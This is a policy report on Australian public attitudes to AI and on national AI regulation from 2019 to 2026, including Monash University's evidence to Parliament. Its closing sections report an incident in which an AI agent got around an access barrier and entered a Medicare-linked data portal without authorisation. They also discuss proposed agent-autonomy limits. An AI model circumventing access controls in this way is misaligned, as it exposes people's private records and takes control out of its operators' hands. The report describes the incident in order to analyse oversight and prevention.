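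Demand for regulation has held up best. The University of Queensland and KPMG (2020) found that 96 per cent of Australians expected AI to be regulated. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reported that 86 per cent wanted a new government body for AI, similar to the one that regulates medicines. That is close to Monash's 87.3 per cent, although the later question described a regulator more clearly. CFOtech Australia reported that 85 per cent of the more than 2,300 people surveyed by the Tech Policy Design Institute backed government oversight.

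People can agree with such questions without giving anything up, so the answers about trade-offs in the 2024 survey are more informative. Two-thirds of respondents would have supported a six-month pause in AI development to let regulators catch up. They also preferred that the government prioritise preventing dangerous outcomes over bringing AI's benefits to everyone.

Australians also continue to rate their own knowledge of AI as low. In 2025, five years after Selwyn and colleagues called for public education, Melbourne Business School found that over 60 per cent of Australians reported low knowledge of AI and only 24 per cent had any training in it. Its survey used a different scale from Monash's, so the two results can't be compared to measure how much knowledge has risen or fallen.

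General support for AI seems to have changed most. In the University of Queensland's 2024 survey, about four in ten people supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it, compared with more than six in ten and about one in ten in Monash's survey. The 1,141 respondents came from the same company's panel as Monash's, so a change in the type of respondent is a less likely explanation. The Queensland survey did use more elaborate weighting, and the rest of its questionnaire focused heavily on risks, whereas Monash's had a section on good causes. These differences might explain some of the fall of more than twenty points, but most of it is probably real.

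Other surveys are consistent with a more cautious public, though none gives a figure directly comparable to Monash's. *Views of Australians towards science and AI* (Biddle 2023) used responses from almost 4,500 adults in April 2023. According to ANU's *Australians sceptical when it comes to future of AI*, 20 per cent were more excited than concerned, 34.4 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 45.4 per cent were equally both. Someone who was equally excited and concerned could easily have told Monash that AI would do more good than harm.

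*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey by Melbourne Business School and KPMG that measured acceptance instead, after giving people a definition of AI. It found that 49 per cent of Australians accepted the use of AI in society. This can't be read as a 14-point fall from 2020, because accepting a technology already in use is different from supporting its development. More people were worried (62 per cent) than optimistic (45 per cent), and some must have been both.

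Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) is better evidence of a trend, because it compares the polling firm's own results over time. In October 2025, 65 per cent of 3,543 adults said that AI creates more problems than it solves, up eight percentage points since 2023. The question did not offer a neutral answer and had no equivalent in 2020, but the result points in the opposite direction from Monash's 69.4 per cent.

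The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body that wants stronger AI safety rules, surveyed 2,010 adults between 20 and 28 January 2026 (*AI attitudes report February 2026*, 2026). Calabrese (2026) wrote for the foundation in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* that many Australians thought the risks outweighed the benefits but did not oppose innovation. The foundation's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright*, based on later focus groups and polling, similarly calls Australians "broadly cautious rather than hostile". That description would also have suited many people in the 2020 surveys once they heard about a particular system's drawbacks.

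People's main fears may have changed along with their level of support. Surveillance and the loss of privacy were the top concerns in 2020, but people in the University of Queensland's survey worried most about AI that acts unsafely or against human values, and surveillance was among their lesser concerns. Part of this shift could be due to which 14 possible harms the researchers asked people to rate.

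Views on extinction are the hardest to compare. Roy Morgan found that 25 per cent of Australians in 2025 believed AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from 20 per cent in 2023. This question is not directly comparable with Monash's, in which 5.1 per cent expected AI's overall effect to be extremely bad, because a person can see a risk of extinction without expecting the overall effect to be that bad. It is unknown how many Australians saw a risk of extinction in 2020.

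## The institute's part in Australian and international AI policy

Nearly nine in ten respondents to the institute's 2020 survey wanted a new AI regulator. The Australian government announced one in November 2026, after moving towards binding rules and then away from them. During this period, Monash University gave evidence to Parliament and its researchers commented on the main decisions. The institute itself appears much less often, although governance and policy was one of its three original areas of work.

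### From voluntary principles to mandatory safeguards

Australia's AI policy began with eight voluntary ethics principles, which the federal industry department published in November 2019. In June 2023 the government opened a consultation on "safe and responsible AI". In its interim response in January 2024, the government accepted that existing law did not deal adequately with the risks, according to Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. The government promised to focus on high-risk settings and leave low-risk uses largely alone.

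The Australian Government then published its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* in September 2024. The proposed guardrails covered matters such as biased data, human oversight and people's ability to challenge a decision. The government offered three ways to make them binding: amending existing laws area by area, passing framework legislation and amending other laws to match, or writing a single AI law for the whole economy.

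In November 2024, a Senate committee that had been studying AI since March backed a single AI law. It argued that amending existing laws one at a time would leave gaps and force Parliament to keep revising many acts as the technology changed. It also wanted the government to treat all general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, as high-risk, partly because Amazon, Meta and Google had avoided its questions about their training data.

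The government instead stressed investment in data centres, telecommunications and workforce training in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, complained that the plan's safety part was little more than a single dot point, and noted that the government had also scrapped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. The government's official reply to the Senate (Australian Government, 2026) is dated March 2026 and reached Parliament on 1 April, about sixteen months after the committee reported.

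Policy changed again in the second half of 2026. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national framework on copyright, education, work and energy (SBS News, *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call*, 2026). Ministers then issued a list of safety priorities, including a digital duty of care and a framework for automated decisions by government. Fraser (2026) welcomed the list as a sign of renewed energy.

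The decisive event seems to have been a security breach in June, when, OpenAI reported, one of its models gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), a new law will require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator will be able to penalise those that don't. The government had set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

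This plan is narrower than the one the Senate committee supported. The 2024 guardrails were about high-risk uses of AI, whoever built the system, while the 2026 duties fall on companies that develop the most advanced models. A hospital using a small firm's biased diagnostic software would probably have come under the first plan, but not the second.

### Monash's evidence to the Senate

The Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists 245 submissions to the Senate inquiry. Monash University made submission 180, but the Monash Data Futures Institute has no separate entry, unlike the AI institutes at UNSW and Deakin University. The only other entry with Monash in its name belongs to Monash DeepNeuron, a student group.

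The institute may still have contributed, since universities often assemble such statements from several departments and the institute's job was to connect them. But Parliament credits only the university, so the arguments are best attributed to Monash rather than the institute. The committee's report draws on them at least three times, in discussing water use, building large models and correcting bias.

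#### A public alternative to the technology companies

Monash's boldest proposal was that Australia press for a global open large language model, the kind of system that generates text in products such as ChatGPT. An international consortium of governments and public science would build it. Monash told the parliamentary committee that technology companies owned the most powerful models and that no Australian project could compete. The committee summarised the proposal in *Developing the AI industry in Australia*.

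The main argument for sharing the work is cost. The committee heard that a model like those behind ChatGPT would need about A$563 million of servers, and probably close to A$1 billion with other equipment. Few governments would spend that on a model that might be out of date within a year or two. A consortium would spread the cost, and an open model would make public researchers less dependent on a foreign company's prices and terms.

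The committee also heard of a cheaper option, which was to adapt an existing model to Australian data for about A$100 million. If ten countries split the cost of a billion-dollar model equally, each would pay about the same amount. Joining the consortium would therefore make sense only if its model were worth more to Australia than an adapted one, perhaps because members controlled the training data and could inspect how the model was made. The ten governments would also have to agree on what went into the model and keep paying for new versions.

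Anton van den Hengel, who directed a research centre at the University of Adelaide's machine learning institute, gave the committee a different reason to build a model. He said the main gain was the infrastructure for an Australian AI industry, and that having the model was a "subsidiary benefit". On that view, a consortium might be a poor substitute, because much of the work and expertise could end up overseas. Monash's proposal makes more sense as a way to provide access to a trustworthy public model than as a way to strengthen Australian industry.

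The committee accepted that competing with the largest companies would be difficult, a point several other witnesses had also made. It agreed with the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, that Australia should concentrate on specialised models and on products built on other people's general-purpose models. It recommended more support in areas where Australia already had an advantage. The committee did not mention an international consortium in its conclusions.

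#### Finding bias and correcting it

Monash also argued that AI could help to "tackle bias", because patterns of bias are easier to identify in an AI system than in human decisions, and so quicker to correct. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* includes this argument, but most of the other evidence in it was about AI making discrimination worse.

The first half of the argument is sound. Suppose an auditor gives a recruitment system 1,000 job applications, then submits them again with only the applicant's gender changed. If the system shortlists 300 of the applications when they are labelled as men's and 240 when they are labelled as women's, the auditor has found a bias without knowing how the system works. The same test would be very hard to run on a manager, who would notice the repeated applications and might behave better while being watched.

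Correcting the bias is harder because the developer has to decide what a fair shortlist would be, change the system, and check that the change has not created a problem for another group. The ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society told the committee that controlling bias at the level of a system's output had not yet proved effective, and that even the largest technology companies struggled with it. Whittle had publicly supported this national centre in 2019.

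The committee's conclusions were closer to the centre's evidence. It noted that automated systems generally work as "black boxes", whose reasoning is hidden from the people they affect, and recommended a right to request meaningful information about significant automated decisions. The auditor's test could show that a recruitment system was unfair to women in general, but a woman it rejected would still need an explanation to challenge her own result.

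#### A tablespoon of water

The third citation, a minor one, is in the environment chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee credits Monash with citing an estimate that one query to an early version of ChatGPT used a tablespoon of water in Europe. It called the ARC Centre's Australian figure of 500 millilitres for every 26 queries slightly higher. That is about 19 millilitres a query, which is more than a European tablespoon (15 millilitres) but less than an Australian one (20 millilitres). Monash was passing on other people's estimate, so the citation is not evidence that the university's own research informed the committee.

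### Evidence on AI in education

A separate House of Representatives inquiry examined generative AI in schools and universities. Monash University told it that educators would have to work out how to teach both with the technology and about it. The distinction is useful because a student can use a chatbot to practise French without learning how it works or when it is likely to be wrong. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts on teachers and education system*, Monash argued that considered use of AI tools would strengthen critical thinking and help students understand large datasets and the consequences of misuse.

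Witnesses already broadly agreed that schools should teach safe and ethical use of generative AI, so Monash's evidence supported a popular position. Parliament of Australia's *Integration practices and policies* also names the university and Monash DeepNeuron as examples of universities and student groups working together on how best to use the technology in education. In both places, the committee credited Monash without mentioning the institute.

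### The institute's own people and events

Chris Marsden, a Monash law professor, was the institute's associate director for global governance in 2023–24. In earlier work on internet law, Marsden had argued for *co-regulation*, in which an industry drafts detailed rules and a public authority approves them and can step in if they fail. This approach lies between rules that a regulator writes alone and the voluntary standard that Australia published in 2024, which companies could ignore. It uses the industry's technical knowledge, but the public authority needs enough expertise to tell when the draft rules are too weak. Marsden held these views before taking the post, so they are better evidence of the experience he brought to the institute than of any position it had agreed on.

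The institute's international events included an AI summit in 2022 in Prato, the Italian city where Monash has a centre. On 6 and 7 July 2023, Joanna Batstone, then the institute's director, led a group of Monash researchers to the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, organised the summit with 40 other UN bodies. Monash University's *Monash at the UN's AI for Good global summit* (2023) names Batstone as the institute's director, so this is one of the few policy-related events where the institute's role is clearly credited.

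Batstone said the group would highlight what AI could do for health, climate, gender equality, infrastructure and other development goals. In India Education Diary's copy of the announcement, *Monash University researchers join AI for Good Global Summit*, Batstone also called Monash the only Australian organisation and the only university with a presence at the summit. That probably refers to formal exhibitors or partners, since academics from many universities speak at these summits. The summit was more a place to present work on AI for social good than to negotiate rules. Neither the Geneva nor the Prato meeting could bind a government, so their value lay in contacts and publicity.

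### Comment on the National AI Plan

Monash researchers have commented on Australian policy mostly in short statements that the university sends to journalists when the government makes an announcement. Geoff Webb, the institute's former research director, contributes regularly. Monash University's *Monash expert* (2024) introduced him only as a professor in the data science and AI department. Webb said that the interim response of January 2024 struck a "measured balance" and that focusing on high-risk uses was sensible. He wanted education for the public as well as experts to come next.

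When the National AI Plan appeared, Webb again found a "sensible balance", this time because the government was delaying legislation until it understood the gaps in existing law. His two comments are hard to reconcile fully, because the interim response he had praised already accepted that existing law was inadequate, and by 2025 the government had spent more than two years consulting. However, a government can know that a law has gaps without knowing how to fill them, and in 2024 Webb had described regulation as a long process.

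Monash University's *Monash expert* also quotes Shonali Krishnaswamy, whom it names as director of the Monash AI Institute. Her comments are the clearest case of the renamed institute's director taking a public position on national policy. She called the plan "very timely" and wanted Australia to use AI responsibly, but "without over-regulation". She also called the government's already announced AI Safety Institute long overdue and hoped it would work with university researchers.

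Both professors wanted much more training. Krishnaswamy said that Australia needed "AI bilingualists", people who are fluent in AI and in their own field, such as finance or health care. This is good advice if firms are buying tools that their staff can't assess. The institute offers similar training through its masterclasses and courses, so it stood to benefit from this advice.

They differed more on the risks to Australia. Krishnaswamy thought that Australian organisations were adopting AI too slowly, citing Singapore, which had set up 50 AI innovation labs in little more than a year. Webb warned of an "economic cliff". In the worst case, Australian businesses would replace workers with AI services from foreign companies, and money once paid as wages would leave the country as fees. Faster adoption could bring that about sooner. Webb wanted industries in which Australia was already strong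 to develop AI products for export, and Krishnaswamy also wanted more home-grown capability. Their advice is compatible only if the government considers who supplies the AI as well as how quickly businesses adopt it.

Other Australian academics were much less satisfied with the plan. According to Bello y Villarino and Fraser, the AI researcher Toby Walsh warned that without guardrails young people risked being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". Monash's two commentators were therefore among the more permissive academics in the debate, at least until the Medicare breach.

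### Comment on the 2026 mandates

Monash's experts responded within hours to Albanese's announcement of 10 November 2026, in a statement that The AIMN republished as *Monash experts* (2026). Webb welcomed the measures but wanted the law to go further and make clear that the creators and deployers of AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. Otherwise, he argued, there could be "legal grey zones" in which nobody was accountable for an autonomous system. He took a firmer position than in his comment on the National AI Plan, though he was also responding to a particular gap that recent incidents had made easier to see.

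Chetan Arora, the faculty's director of education in software systems and cybersecurity, also called the measures a good first step. He thought the old practice of relying on companies to report their own failures had not worked in the Medicare case, when news of the breach took about three months to reach the government and then went to a generic inbox. But mandatory reporting starts only after something has gone wrong. Arora thought the original failure was in the permissions. The company had given an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) a vague goal and no firm instruction about when to stop, and when the agent met a barrier, it looked for a way around it.

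Arora proposed a documented "delegated-autonomy boundary" for every agent in use, listing what the agent may do unsupervised, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. An agent that was denied access would have to stop and report back. For especially powerful agents, he also wanted companies to justify in advance why the task needed autonomy at all. He compared this with the privacy assessments and safety cases that other high-risk fields already require.

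If a company asked an agent to collect public health statistics, Arora's boundary might let the agent download published tables but require approval before it created an account. The boundary would forbid any attempt to bypass a login, so the agent would stop at a password page even if it could guess the password and the missing table was behind it. Under Webb's proposal, the company could choose its own precautions, but would know it had to answer for the consequences if they failed.

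The two proposals could work together, and neither man rejected the other's. Legal responsibility can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but it works best when a victim can prove who caused the harm and how much it cost. That is difficult when an agent has looked at private records and nobody can trace what followed. Arora's boundary could prevent the breach, and an inspector could check beforehand that the boundary was in place, but an agent may not follow a written limit. The company would also have to restrict the agent's access so that it could not cross the boundary.

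Arora said that Australia was ahead of most of the world simply by proposing mandatory obligations. That is generous, since the Senate committee had acknowledged two years earlier that some major jurisdictions were further ahead, and the Australian duties were not yet law. The statement identifies Arora and Webb as members of the Faculty of IT and does not present their proposals as the institute's. The announcement was also a response to public alarm about AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) described. That alarm explains the announcement's timing better than any university's advice does.
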